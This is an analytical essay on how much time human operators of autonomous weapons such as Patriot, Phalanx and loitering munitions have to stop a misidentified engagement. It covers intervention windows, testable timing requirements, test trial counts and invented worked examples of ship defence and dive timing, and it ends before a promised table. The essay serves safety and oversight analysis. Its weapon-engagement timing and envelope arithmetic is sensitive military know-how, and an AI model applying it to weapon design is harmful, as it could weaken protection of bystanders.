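# Time limits on autonomous weapon engagements and the time a human operator needs to intervene

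## How an automated engagement unfolds and where a person can stop it

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once a person has switched it on, can select and attack targets without further human action. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) compares three current official definitions, which differ in detail. US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 (2023) covers any system that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes respect for the laws of war, uses nearly the same words but does not mention activation. The third definition adds that the system can "identify" its target. It comes from a draft of 5 June 2026 by the chair of the expert group that discusses these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty restricting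 particular kinds of arms.

Armed forces have used such weapons for decades. Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that defends ships against incoming missiles, entered service with the US Navy in 1980. According to Sari, it completes search, detection, threat evaluation, tracking, firing and kill assessment without operator input. The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) cites a survey that found 49 existing weapons meeting its definition. These weapons generally attack objects such as missiles, aircraft and radars, and a person supervises almost all of the weapons in real time.

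Any of these weapons can attack the wrong thing. A *misidentification* occurs when the system or its crew classifies a friendly, civilian or otherwise protected object as a valid target. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), from the Washington think tank CNAS, cites an analysis of operations in Afghanistan in which misidentification caused about half of the civilian casualties that US forces inflicted, and human operators made most of those mistakes. A supervisor can still prevent the harm if there is time to notice the error, decide what to do, and send a command while it can still take effect. The time available depends on the weapon and on how far the engagement has gone.

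### From detection to impact

An engagement runs through detection, tracking, classification, selection, launch, flight and impact. Official lists divide it differently, but the order is much the same. The US military specification *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, for instance, groups a warship's work into four functions. Patriot, the US Army's air defence missile, is a good example because an older Army handbook chapter, *Patriot Air Defense System*, describes its engagement step by step.

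Patriot's radar searches an area, detects an object and tracks it, and a computer in the control station processes the track. No missile has been launched yet, so a person can stop the engagement by taking the system out of automatic mode. Commanders also restrict in advance what a crew may fire at. *FM 3-01*, the U.S. Army's air and missile defence manual of December 2020, defines three settings for this. Under "weapons hold", units fire only in self-defence or on a higher order. Under "weapons tight", the normal setting, they may fire only at targets they have identified as hostile. Under "weapons free", they may fire at anything they have not positively identified as friendly.

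Next, the object is classified as unknown, friendly or hostile. Misidentification usually happens at this stage, and the criteria make it possible. In the Army's examples, a crew may declare an aircraft hostile because it appears to be in an attack posture or does not give the right friendly identification code. A civilian aircraft with a faulty transponder could meet the second criterion. Under "weapons free", even an object labelled "unknown" can be attacked, so someone has to establish that it is friendly to protect it. A person who corrects the label at this stage stops the engagement before anything is fired.

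The system then selects a target. Sari argues that selection is a gradual narrowing with human and machine parts. An operator who sends out a weapon to find a certain kind of vehicle has already chosen the category, and the weapon finds the individual vehicle. The moment that matters for timing is when the system settles on an individual object, because until then there is no particular engagement to stop. On Patriot, a person can at this point order "engage hold", which blocks automatic engagement of that one target.

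The computer launches the missile by sending a command to the launcher over fibre-optic cable or radio. The radar picks up the missile and opens a two-way data link with it. The computer then steers the missile towards the target, and the missile's own seeker takes over part of the tracking. The fuse arms close to the target, and the warhead detonates.

Whether a person can stop a missile in flight depends partly on which order they give. In Army doctrine, "hold fire" is the emergency order to stop firing and, "if technically possible", prevent missiles already in the air from intercepting. "Cease engagement" and "engage hold" halt the firing sequence but let missiles in flight continue. If a supervisor recognises a friendly aircraft after launch and calls "cease engagement", the missile can therefore still hit it. Even "hold fire" may not stop the missile, because a missile that receives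 guidance data over a link may not accept an abort command.

### The point of no return and the time before it

The *point of no return* is the last moment when an abort command can reach the weapon and still prevent the harm. It can come at launch, close to impact, or before the weapon has found a target.

| Weapon | Point of no return | What a person can still do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Gun | The firing of each round | Stop the rounds that have not yet fired |
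| Interceptor that cannot be recalled | Launch | Hold back further missiles |
| Interceptor that accepts an abort | Shortly before the warhead takes effect | Nothing for that missile |
| Loitering munition with a working link | Late in the dive, when it can no longer turn away or disarm | Nothing for that munition |
| Search weapon with no link | Launch, before it has selected anything | Nothing for that weapon |

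*Time to engagement* (T_E) is the time from the system's selection of a target to the point of no return. For a gun or an interceptor that cannot be recalled, it covers only the interval between selection and firing, however long the flight. A loitering munition, which circles over an area before it dives, allows more time if it can break off its attack. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) reports that most loitering munitions are meant to operate under supervision, either through onboard sensors and a communication link or through outside surveillance. A person who sees a mistake through outside surveillance still needs a link to the munition to stop the attack.

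LOCAAS, a US weapon for hunting mobile missile launchers, is a real example of the design in the last row of the table. It could fly out as far as 70 miles, search an area of 62 square miles and destroy whatever matched its target library. According to CNAS, the Pentagon never fielded it because its leaders thought the risk of unintended engagements was too high, especially over larger areas or longer missions. A data link could have solved the problem, but it would have added cost and new vulnerabilities. Without one, the point of no return comes before the weapon selects a target, so T_E is negative and even a quick supervisor could not have corrected a wrong choice.

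*System delay* (T_S) is the part of T_E that the equipment takes to show the selection to the operator and carry the operator's command to the weapon. The rest, T_E minus T_S, is the *intervention window*. If a system selects an aircraft 20 seconds before the point of no return, and needs two seconds to display the selection and one more to deliver a command, the window is 17 seconds. The operator's *response time* (T_H), which runs from the first visible cue to the entry of a command, has to fit inside the window. Engineers should state T_H as a percentile, such as the time within which 95 out of 100 responses arrive, because an average doesn't show how long the slow responses take.

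A *duration limit* sets the longest period for which a weapon may search and attack without new human input. *Increasing Complexity* (2023), by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, describes this period, in which a deployed weapon can apply force without direct human approval. A shorter limit gives the supervisor no more time to intervene in any single engagement, but it reduces the time in which the surroundings can change after a person last looked at them.

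Both kinds of time are part of the *operating envelope*, the set of speeds, ranges, target types, numbers, places and link conditions in which a system is approved for use. Existing envelopes are mostly narrow. The ICRC notes that forces activate autonomous modes mainly for limited periods, against objects or vehicles, and in places with fewer civilians, such as the open sea.

### What happens if the person does nothing

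In a *human-authorised engagement*, the weapon fires only after a person approves. A *human-supervised engagement* goes ahead unless a person stops it. Military writers call the first "human in the loop" and the second "human on the loop".

The same equipment can often work either way. The Army manual *Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations* explains that Patriot, depending on its mode, executes engagements automatically or waits for the operator's command, and that the operator can override any automatic decision. The US Navy's Ship Self-Defense System can either recommend an engagement to operators on a display or fire the weapons automatically, according to the training text *Phalanx Close-in Weapon System (CIWS)*. Boulanin and colleagues write that robotic sentry guns find a target by themselves but leave the decision to shoot to a control centre.

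If the operator is still working out what the object is when the window closes, the human-authorised system does not fire and the human-supervised system does. A response that takes too long may therefore let a real missile through to the ship in the first case, and lead to an airliner or a friendly jet being shot down in the second. The length of the window thus matters much more for protecting bystanders under supervision. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) raises the question of whether a weapon counts as controlled at all when the person has only a very restricted time to veto. A formal power to veto does not settle this, because an operator who needs longer than the window to respond cannot use it.

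*Lost-link behaviour* is what a weapon does by default when it can no longer receive commands. A weapon that needs remote approval for each shot will not fire without its link, unless somebody has programmed an exception. A human-supervised weapon that keeps operating after losing its link is no longer supervised. Designers can guard against this with fail-safes, and Boulanin and colleagues note that some existing systems switch themselves off, cancel the mission or self-destruct in situations beyond their programming.

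Army doctrine also has a rule for crews that lose all contact with headquarters. In "autonomous operations", the commander of the firing unit takes full responsibility for engagements, under the existing rules and the last directives received. Despite the name, a person is still at the console, but higher authority can no longer correct that person.

### Why designers shorten the sequence

Slowing a weapon down would give its supervisor more time to intervene, but it would often defeat the weapon's purpose. Defenders cannot control how fast an incoming missile arrives, and Boulanin and colleagues observe that forces typically use autonomous weapons where the time from identification to the use of force is too short for human capabilities. NAVSEA, the US Navy's ship systems command, describes the Aegis air defence system on the Navy's cruisers and destroyers as built around rapid reaction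 and automation to minimise dependence on the operator.

Some of the shortening comes from removing layers of command while keeping a person in place. The Army's Avenger units and its defences against rockets and mortars face threats that "cannot wait for authorizations" through the usual chain, so the Army delegates the decision to the lowest level that the rules allow. The operator has a smaller role with the active protection systems that guard tanks against rockets. These systems work autonomously, and the operator deactivates them if the surroundings make their use problematic. The operator effectively decides when the system is in use and has hardly any say over a single shot. *Meaningful human command* (2023) addresses this situation and considers whether people could use an "advance control directive" to authorise actions beforehand when events will outpace human comprehension. Such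 a directive might settle who is responsible, but it could not catch a misidentification that nobody had foreseen.

The number of targets also matters, because an operator with enough time for one may have far too little for twenty that arrive together. CNAS traces the postwar move towards automated air defence to the kamikaze raids off Okinawa in 1945, and then to the threat of atomic attack from the air. Patriot and Aegis have automatic modes for raids that would overwhelm their operators.

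Jamming is another reason to build weapons that can work without a data link, because a weapon that depends on a link fails when an enemy blocks it. One Patriot variant of the late 1980s, built to attack distant jamming aircraft, can fly three times longer than the standard missile without its data link to the radar. This is a sensible way to counter jamming, but a person would also need a link to call the missile back. The better a weapon works without communications, the longer a person may be unable to stop it.

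### What supervision needs besides time

According to the ICRC, effective supervision requires the operator to have continuous awareness of the situation, enough time to intervene, and a mechanism for doing so, such as a permanent communication link or direct physical controls. An operator who has lost track of events must spend part of the available time catching up, and a slow link also reduces the time left to intervene.

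Operators need time to intervene, but they may not use it well even when they have plenty. The best-known reason is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. Boulanin and colleagues report research showing that the more reliable operators believe a system to be, the less likely they are to monitor it properly, and that the risk is high when they have several tasks or several systems to watch. Improving a system's reliability can therefore weaken human monitoring. Requiring human approval before each shot does not remove the problem. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems* (2019) argues that if a machine ranks options and its top choice is right often enough, users will start to pick it automatically, more so under time pressure, until their approval is a formality. This is an argument, not an experimental result, but it is consistent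 with the research on monitoring.

The ICRC also describes a "moral buffer", in which operators shift responsibility for the outcome onto the machine, and warns that intervening can itself be dangerous. An aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, and a pilot who takes over from the autopilot without knowing what the aircraft is doing may crash it. Diverting or destroying a missile over a populated area is presumably dangerous too. An abort command therefore has to come in time and have a safe result.

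For these reasons the ICRC treats the ability to supervise, intervene and deactivate as an absolute minimum and "no panacea". It suggests designing safeguards so that the operator always gets an alert, and always has enough time to intervene or give authorisation, before the system starts an attack. This suits guns and interceptors that cannot be recalled, because the operator can intervene only before they fire. Applied strictly, though, it would also forbid automatic fire against any threat that arrives faster than a person can respond, which is the kind of threat navies bought Phalanx to stop.

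## Writing a time limit as a requirement that can be tested

A rule that an operator must have "enough time" to intervene is hard to enforce, because the manufacturer and the test team can disagree about how much is enough. Specifying a number of seconds resolves this only if the rule also defines what starts the clock, what stops it and how often the operator must succeed. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), which advises government test teams, warns that requirements for autonomous behaviour are often inconsistent, poorly defined or "untestable". In its example, a robot arm must grasp a tool under one requirement but may not touch any object under another. The phrase "time limit" can cause similar confusion in weapon requirements because it can mean three different things.

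### Three kinds of time limit

A *maximum correction time* limits how long the operator and the equipment together may take to notice a wrong engagement and stop it. A *guaranteed minimum delay* requires at least a set time between the weapon's selection of a target and the point of no return. A *duration limit* applies to the whole search rather than to a single engagement. A weapon can satisfy any one of these and still destroy the wrong object, as some invented examples show.

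| Limit | Example | How the wrong object can still be destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum correction time | Operator and equipment can stop a wrong engagement within 18 seconds | The weapon fires after 10 seconds |
| Guaranteed minimum delay | The weapon waits at least 20 seconds after selecting a target | The operator needs 30 seconds to recognise the error |
| Duration limit | The weapon searches for at most 30 minutes | It attacks three seconds after selecting a target |

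A correction time and a minimum delay are useful only together, because the weapon has to wait at least as long as the correction takes. A duration limit serves a different purpose. In *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Puscas (2022) cites a list of controls from the chair of the expert group on these weapons. The list includes the "time-frame of operation" along with tasks, target profiles and area, all of which a commander can decide before launch. Puscas treats the ability to monitor and override the weapon as another form of control, which operators need when circumstances change after the planning.

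The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) requires a weapon to complete its engagements within the timeframe its commander intended, or else to stop or ask for new input. It also defines an operator-supervised weapon as one that operators can stop "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", which in effect sets a deadline for correction but doesn't specify a number.

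Careless wording can reverse the effect of a safety limit. Suppose a contract sets "a maximum time before a misidentified target is destroyed" of 20 seconds. A weapon that shoots down an airliner after five seconds complies, while one that takes 30 seconds does not, so the manufacturer could improve its result by making the weapon faster. Changing "maximum" to "minimum" helps a little, but a weapon that waits 20 seconds without alerting anyone and then fires would still comply. The contract should instead set a deadline by which the operator's command to stop has taken effect and the airliner is safe.

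### The timing condition

A supervisor can meet that deadline when

T_H + T_S ≤ T_E

The operator's response time plus the system delay must not exceed the time to engagement. In the earlier example, the operator had 17 of the 20 seconds. In real systems each term varies, so the result depends on which values the engineers use.

T_E should be the time available in the shortest case in the operating envelope. Suppose a weapon leaves 60 seconds against a slow aircraft far away and 20 seconds against a fast one nearby, for an average of 40 seconds. If the operator needs 35 seconds and the system delay is three seconds, the condition holds for the average, but the operator would be too late whenever a fast aircraft came close. Range and speed largely determine which case is shortest. The Department of Defense guidebook describes software that searches a simulation for conditions in which a system's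 behaviour changes abruptly, and engineers could use such a search to find short cases they had not thought of. If the shortest case leaves too little time, the approving authority can remove it from the envelope.

They should use a high percentile for T_H. Suppose an operator responds 100 times, taking six seconds in 90 cases and 26 seconds in the other ten. The average is eight seconds, well within a 17-second window, but one response in ten comes too late. An operator will probably also be slowest when the evidence is ambiguous or several targets need attention, which is when misidentification is likely and a late response does the most harm.

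Errors that become visible only after selection are harder to correct. Suppose an aircraft's transponder starts to reply eight seconds after the weapon selects the aircraft as a target. The operator's response time starts with that cue, so the window shrinks from 17 seconds to nine. The Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Safety Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2007) describes a related danger, in which an unmanned system delivers a weapon to a target that is no longer hostile, although a person could have recognised the change. Engineers can add the delay before the cue to the left side of the inequality. Otherwise they should state that the requirement covers only errors visible at the moment of selection, so that nobody relies on it for errors that appear later.

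### Dividing the time between people and equipment

Different teams usually build the sensor, the display and the communication link, so each needs its own share of the total. An invented budget for a T_E of 20 seconds might look like this:

| Part of the sequence | Time allowed | How often it may overrun |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor data and selection reach the console | 1 second | 0.1% |
| Display shows the alert | 1 second | 0.1% |
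| Person notices, decides and enters a command | 15 seconds | 0.6% |
| Link carries the command and the weapon obeys | 1 second | 0.2% |
| Reserve | 2 seconds | |
| Total | 20 seconds | 1% |

The last column matters because each part can add to the chance of an overrun. If engineers gave each of the four working parts a time that it met in 95% of cases, up to 20% of engagements could contain an overrun. In the budget above, the separate chances sum to 1%, so the chance of any overrun is at most 1%. This limit holds even if the parts tend to overrun together, as they might when a large raid overloads the processor and the operator at once.

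A budget also shows trade-offs, such as how much of the time gained from a faster link an extra confirmation screen would use up. But testing each part separately is not enough, and testers also have to time the complete sequence with a person taking part. The Department of Defense guidebook warns that delay or noise in one component can cause problems throughout the rest of the process, and that tests with ideal inputs lead people to overestimate the whole system. For example, a display that shows an alert within a second on a test bench may take three seconds when it has 40 aircraft to draw.

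### A model requirement

With these pieces in place, a requirement for an invented air defence weapon could read as follows:

> Throughout its operating envelope, the weapon shall leave at least 20 seconds between selecting a target and the point of no return. If the target is a friendly, civilian or otherwise protected object, the operator shall recognise this and the weapon shall carry out the stop command within 20 seconds of selection, in at least 99% of cases. Operators shall wrongly stop no more than 5% of engagements against valid targets. These figures apply to trained service operators at the end of a full watch, with the largest permitted number of targets and the slowest permitted link. If fewer than 20 seconds remain at selection, if the alert does not appear within two seconds, or if the link fails, the weapon shall not fire without an operator's approval.

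The intervention time is measured from when the system selects the target to when the weapon carries out the operator's command. Starting the measurement when the operator notices the mistake would exclude the time taken to notice it, which may be most of the total. If the measurement ended when the operator pressed the button, a system could meet the requirement even if the link took ten seconds to deliver the command.

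The 99% covers every misidentification, including those the operator never questions. If the rule required only that 99% of stop commands arrive in time, an operator who accepted every wrong target would satisfy it, having issued no late commands. The limit on wrongful stops is needed because a crew could otherwise meet the 99% requirement by stopping every engagement, which would make the weapon useless for defence. How strict both percentages should be depends on the harm each kind of mistake could do. A weapon near a civil air route needs a stricter figure for misidentifications than one guarding a ship far from other traffic.

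The default action needs careful wording because the weapon cannot detect that it has chosen the wrong target, which is why it needs a supervisor for that error. It can detect that too little time remains, that the alert is late or that the link has failed, so the model requirement uses these conditions to trigger the default. The guidebook describes a suitable mechanism called runtime assurance, in which a simpler, predictable program monitors the autonomous software and can force it into a safe state, in this case withholding fire.

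Such a default changes a human-supervised engagement into a human-authorised one whenever supervision would be ineffective. A nominally supervised weapon that leaves its operator five seconds to do a 15-second task behaves like what CNAS (2015) calls a fully autonomous system, in which a person cannot intervene. If a force wants to fire automatically at threats that leave the operator less than 20 seconds, it can write an exception for particular threats and places. It should then rely on those restrictions to protect bystanders, and not claim that the operator protects them.

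A correction deadline leaves designers free to choose how to meet it. They can use a clearer alert, a faster link, a weapon that selects its targets earlier or a narrower envelope. This answers the objection that numbers in a requirement restrict designers' choices. The 2007 safety guide keeps its own principles "intentionally general and not prescriptive" so that engineers can reach the same goal in several ways. That is a good reason not to prescribe a particular screen or button, but a deadline does not prescribe either.

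### How many errors extra time would prevent

An operator who has enough time to intervene may still fail to recognise a mistake. In a hypothetical example, a weapon misidentifies the target in ten of 1,000 engagements. The operator's intervention would come too late in 5% of those ten cases, so lack of time prevents the operator from stopping 0.5 errors on average. The operator wrongly accepts 30% of the remaining 9.5, or 2.85, so about 3.4 of the ten errors are not stopped.

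As a formula, with N engagements, a misidentification rate m, a late share l and a wrongly accepted share a, the expected number is

N × m × [l + (1 − l) × a]

Unlimited time would reduce l to zero, but the total would fall only from about 3.4 to 3.0, because the operator would wrongly accept 30% of the cases that used to be late. Halving the share of wrongly accepted errors to 15% would reduce the total to about 1.9, and halving the misidentification rate to 0.5% would reduce it to about 1.7. With these numbers, lengthening the window is the least effective of the three improvements.

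Different numbers would change the ranking: if half of all interventions came too late, more time would be the obvious priority. The example also assumes that extra time does not affect the operator's judgement, but a rushed operator may accept more wrong targets than one who has time to check. Experiments on automation bias give a better idea of how large a share of wrong targets operators can accept.

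The same calculation should include wrongful stops. If the operator also stops 2% of the 990 correct engagements, about 20 valid targets are spared and fewer than seven errors are caught, so only about one stop in four would be right. Commanders who see that record may discourage operators from intervening, which could raise the accepted share.

### Testing with inserted misidentifications

In that example, testers who only watched the weapon operate would see ten misidentifications in 1,000 engagements. They would need about 30,000 engagements to see 300. Inserting errors deliberately is much quicker.

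To test an air defence crew, the test team could feed the console a simulated airliner with a failed transponder and make the software label it hostile. The rest of the display would show accurate data, such as the aircraft climbing steadily along a civil air route. The crew would have to notice the contradiction and stop the engagement. The equipment would record when the system selected the target, when the first cue appeared, when the operator entered a command and when the simulated weapon responded. The testers can use these four times to calculate T_S and T_H separately and see which caused a failure.

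Testers can do this without endangering anyone. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which sets rules for operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, requires test organisations to combine the live system with simulation so that they can explore failures safely. It also requires a set of test data, which may include "spurious or erroneous inputs", that the developers never see, so that they cannot tune the software to the test. The crew should also not know which engagements contain an inserted error or how many do.

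A trial succeeds if the crew stops a wrong engagement in time, and fails if the command is late or never comes. Timing only the attempted stops would be misleading. In the invented example above, more than nine in ten of them were on time, but a third of the errors still went through. The test also needs plenty of valid targets, so that testers can count how often the crew wrongly stops a valid engagement. Defense Acquisition Magazine (2025) proposes a similar approach for test flights of AI-controlled aircraft, with a scale for rating each intervention by the pilot. Evaluators would have to check whether the intervention was appropriate or reduced safety margins.

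### How many trials are enough

The standard calculation starts from a crew that only just misses the requirement. If its true success rate is slightly below 99%, its chance of succeeding in n independent trials in a row is slightly below 0.99ⁿ. That figure drops below 5% at 299 trials. A crew that completes 299 trials without a failure has therefore shown a success rate of at least 99%, with 95% confidence. In general, the number of failure-free trials needed for a success rate p is the first whole number at or above

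ln(0.05) ÷ ln(p)

Demonstrating a success rate of at least 95% with 95% confidence requires 59 trials without a failure, and demonstrating 99.9% requires 2,995. By the same arithmetic, the longest of 59 independent response times is at or above the true 95th percentile with 95% confidence, and the longest of 299 is at or above the 99th. A test with 20 trials cannot support a claim about the slowest 1% of responses, even if the average is good.

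The test plan can allow for one failure, but this must be decided before testing starts. Showing 99% success with one permitted failure takes 473 trials, and showing 95% takes 93. If testers kept adding trials after each failure until the results met the requirement, the stated confidence would be too high. The manufacturer also needs a margin above the required success rate, because a crew and weapon that truly succeed in 99.9% of cases still have about a one-in-four chance of at least one failure in 299 trials.

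These numbers apply to one set of conditions. If testers spread 299 trials over day and night, good and bad links, and quiet and busy skies, most of the trials may fall in the easy conditions, and testers may miss a poor result in the worst one. Testing six conditions separately to the same standard would take 1,794 trials. Testers can run fewer trials by using simulation to find the hardest permitted conditions and concentrating the trials there.

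The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent, which is hard to achieve with people. Ten operators who complete 30 trials each produce 300 results, but an operator who misses one kind of error will probably miss it again. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (k − 1) × r, where k is the number of trials per person and r measures how similar one person's results are. With k at 30 and a modest r of 0.1, the 300 trials count as about 77 independent ones. If no trial failed, they would support a claim of roughly 96% success instead of 99%. Repeating one scenario has much the same effect, because a crew that has already seen three faulty transponders expects a fourth. Using more operators with fewer trials each, and many kinds of error, gives stronger evidence for the same effort.

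Warning the crew also makes the result look better, because an operator who has been told to expect misidentifications in the next hour is already looking for them. In service, the same operator might watch correct engagements for weeks before seeing an error. A realistic test would therefore hide its inserted errors among many ordinary engagements, but this soon takes too long. With one inserted error in every ten engagements, 299 trials take 2,990 engagements, or about 250 hours at the console at five minutes each. Even that error rate is ten times the rate in the invented risk example. Test teams will usually have to accept a higher rate than in service, and they should report it so that readers can treat the measured response times as optimistic.

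A simulator test lacks the fear and confusion of combat, even when the error is well hidden. The guidebook recommends tests that account for stress, workload and fatigue, but acknowledges that its methods for human-machine teams assume that responses are predictable and carry over to other settings, which may not be true under stress. A successful test is therefore good evidence of how trained people perform in test conditions, but weaker evidence of how they would perform under attack. A programme can partly make up for this by leaving some spare time in the time budget.

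### What published US test rules ask for

US rules already require much of the testing described above. The Department of Defense's *DoDI 5000.89* (2020) calls for developmental tests in which actual operators carry out complete scenarios in a controlled environment. Under Manual 5000.101, evaluators are to examine the user's ability to "recognize and react to" unexpected behaviour before it leads to unintended results. The manual also lists response time, but this is how quickly the system responds to the user, which is part of T_S. The manual does not yet apply to systems that use reinforcement learning or generative AI.

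The 2025 guidebook addresses the operator more directly. For human-supervised systems, it recommends testing whether the system detects anomalies and alerts the person, and whether the person can respond effectively. It suggests response time as a measure. It also recommends a hazard analysis that looks for commands that come too early, too late or in the wrong order. One team applied this method before test flights of a drone controlled by a neural network, after the mandatory safety reviews were complete. It found 50 further safety-critical issues, including unclear handovers between the person and the software, and made 49 changes to the test procedures. An ordinary safety review can apparently miss timing problems, although the guidebook does not report how many of the 50 issues concerned timing.

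None of these rules and recommendations sets a time limit in seconds for stopping a misidentified engagement. Nor does Directive 3000.09, although it makes senior officials responsible for "concrete, testable requirements". Such a limit may exist in the specifications of individual weapons, which are often restricted, or in the rules of other countries. Defense Acquisition Magazine reports that current regulations and guidance for aircraft with AI systems lack standardised terms for testing, and in many cases lack the terms altogether. As far as these public US documents show, each programme has to choose its own deadline, percentile and number of trials, and outsiders cannot check whether it has done so.

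## How the operator's response time limits where and how a weapon may operate

Once a programme has measured how long its operators take to respond, it can treat that time as fixed and work out which operating conditions leave them enough time to intervene. The time to engagement must be at least T_H + T_S, so the programme excludes any combination of range, speed, link delay and number of targets that provides less. The remaining combinations form the timing part of the operating envelope.

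Designers have more freedom when their own weapon, rather than the enemy's, determines how long an engagement lasts. The designers of a loitering munition can decide how fast it dives and from how far away, while a ship under missile attack has to respond before the missiles arrive.

### A ship under missile attack

In this invented example, a target flies towards a ship at 300 m/s. The ship must hit it at least 2 km away, using an interceptor that flies at 600 m/s and that nobody can recall after launch. The system takes four seconds to classify the target.

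The interceptor needs 3.3 seconds to fly 2 km, and in that time the target covers 1 km, so the ship must launch when the target is 3 km away. Classification adds another 1.2 km, so without an operator's check the ship has to detect the target at 4.2 km. If an operator needs eight seconds to check the target before launch, the target comes 2.4 km closer in that time, and the ship has to detect it at 6.6 km. Each second the operator takes adds 300 m to the required detection range, as would each second of system delay, which the example leaves out.

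In general, the required detection range D is

D = R + v × (R/u + t_c + T_S + T_H)

where R is the nearest permitted interception, v the target's speed, u the interceptor's speed and t_c the classification time. If the radar's range is fixed, the same formula gives the fastest target that an operator can check:

v = (D − R) ÷ (R/u + t_c + T_S + T_H)

With a radar that detects targets at 10 km, the operator has enough time to check targets moving at up to about 520 m/s. Without an operator, the ship could fire in time at targets moving at up to about 1,090 m/s. Between those speeds, a person can't check the target before the ship has to fire, so the navy has to decide in advance what the weapon may do.

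Prengaman, Wetzlar and Bailey (2001), of the Johns Hopkins laboratory that helped develop the US Navy's Ship Self-Defense System, describe the same problem on real ships in *Integrated Ship Defense*. A missile that skims the sea may come over the horizon only about 10 nautical miles (18.5 km) away, and at half a nautical mile per second it hits the ship 20 seconds later. They estimate that a typical manual decision takes 15 seconds and conclude that a person cannot be part of the process. A ship with the invented interceptor above could detect such a missile as late as 8.8 km away if no person were involved, but would have to detect it at about 22.7 km, which is beyond the horizon, to leave a person 15 seconds.

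### The cost of losing a second shot

The operator's eight-second check can also leave the ship without time for a second shot at the missile. Suppose the system needs two seconds to establish that the first interceptor missed. To launch again when the target is at 3 km, the ship must attempt the first interception at 3.6 km, which means launching at 5.4 km and detecting the target at 6.6 km. One shot with an operator's check requires the same detection range, so a ship that detects the target at 6.6 km has time for the check or the second shot, but not both. Doing both requires detection at 9 km if the operator checks only before the first launch, and at 12.6 km if the operator takes another eight seconds before the second.

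Prengaman and colleagues calculate the value of extra shots by assuming that each has the same independent chance of success. With a 70% chance per shot, one of the values they use, the results are:

| Shots at each missile | Chance of stopping one missile | Chance of stopping all four in a raid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 24% |
| 2 | 91% | 69% |
| 3 | 97% | 90% |

By one estimate, a ship typically needs a 99.5% chance of defeating each missile, which takes about three engagements per missile. By that standard, giving up one engagement seriously weakens the ship's defense.

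Whether the operator's check is worthwhile depends on how often the system selects the wrong object. In the earlier risk example, the operator wrongly accepts 30% of the system's errors. At that rate, if one of 100 selected objects is a friendly aircraft, replacing the second shot with a check saves about 0.7 aircraft on average and lets through about 21 more missiles. If 50 are friendly or civilian, the check saves about 35 aircraft and lets through ten or eleven more missiles. These figures leave out the valid engagements that the operator would wrongly stop. Even so, a navy could sensibly allow automatic fire in the open sea during a war and require a check near a busy air route in a crisis.

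Firing two interceptors together would restore the 91% without taking more time if their misses were independent. But a decoy that draws off one interceptor will often draw off the other, and the ship would use two missiles on every target.

The National Research Council's *Naval Forces' Capability for Theater Missile Defense* (2001) describes combinations of missile speed, altitude and radar signature that allowed the ships of the time only one or two shots, or none. Some missiles then in service were meant to limit the defender to a single launch. Missiles and defences have both changed since, but whenever a ship has only one shot, a delay of a few seconds by the operator can leave it with no missile defence.

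### A diving munition

In this second invented example, a loitering munition selects a vehicle and immediately begins a 1,000 m dive at 50 m/s. The dive takes 20 seconds. The point of no return comes three seconds before impact and the system delay is two seconds, so the operator has 15 seconds to intervene. At 100 m/s the dive takes ten seconds and the operator has only five.

If the operator needs 12 seconds and the system delay is two seconds, the dive has to last at least 17 seconds, including the three seconds that T_E excludes. A munition that dives over 1,000 m must therefore fly slower than about 59 m/s, and one that dives at 100 m/s has to start 1,700 m out. The same calculation gives the longest acceptable system delay. For a 1,000 m dive at 50 m/s, T_E is 17 seconds, so the delay can be up to five seconds. At 100 m/s, T_E is seven seconds, which is less than the operator needs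 even with no delay.

These figures may overstate the operator's time in the fast dive, because they keep the point of no return at three seconds before impact. If the munition aborts by turning away, and its maximum sideways acceleration is the same at both speeds, a given turn takes twice as long at twice the speed. The point of no return would then come six seconds before impact at 100 m/s. The operator would have two seconds instead of five, and the dive would have to start 2,000 m out. Disarming the warhead instead avoids this problem, although the munition still hits something.

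Starting the dive further away helps only if the operator can see what the target is. Suppose the vehicle is a bus, but the operator can recognise it on camera only within 1,200 m. If the munition begins its dive at 1,700 m, the operator sees an unclear shape for the first 500 m. At 100 m/s, just seven seconds of the window remain after the bus becomes recognisable. The greater distance could also make the munition's own classification less accurate. A slower dive avoids both problems but makes the munition easier to shoot down and gives the target longer to move.

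### One operator and several weapons

An operator who supervises several munitions may receive more than one alert at once. Suppose the operator checks alerts one at a time and each takes five seconds, because the targets are easier to recognise than in the previous example. In a 15-second window, the operator can check three simultaneous alerts, finishing them after five, ten and 15 seconds. The operator would finish a fourth at 20 seconds, after that munition's point of no return. The largest permitted number of simultaneous alerts is the intervention window divided by the time per alert, rounded down.

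This leaves no spare time. If the first alert takes eight seconds, the operator finishes the third after 18 seconds, too late for any command. If the operator needs two more seconds to adjust to each new image, the limit falls to two. Experiments on people who supervise several vehicles can show how long such delays are.

The order in which an operator checks alerts matters when their time windows differ. With windows of 5, 10 and 15 seconds, an operator who starts with the shortest can check all three in time, but one who starts with the longest misses the 5-second alert. The display should therefore sort alerts by the time remaining rather than by when they arrived.

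The average workload is a poor guide to how often alerts coincide. If ten munitions each raise one alert every ten minutes, independently of each other, only about one 15-second period in 7,500 will contain four or more alerts. But ten munitions that circle over the same road may all select targets when a convoy appears. At five seconds per alert, a single operator would take 50 seconds to check all ten. To guarantee the operator enough time, the software has to limit how many munitions may attack at once and keep the others circling.

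The CBU-105, a dispenser that the US used in Iraq in 2003, releases 40 small submunitions, each of which can select and attack an armoured vehicle within seconds. CNAS estimates that checking each attack would require 40 operators and calls this prohibitive. Even 40 operators would not be enough if each needed longer than the few seconds available.

### Choices when the window is too short

If the ship detects the missile at 5.4 km, its operator has four seconds to intervene but needs eight. The operator of the munition that starts its dive at 1,000 m and flies at 100 m/s has five seconds but needs 12. The table shows the available choices and their drawbacks.

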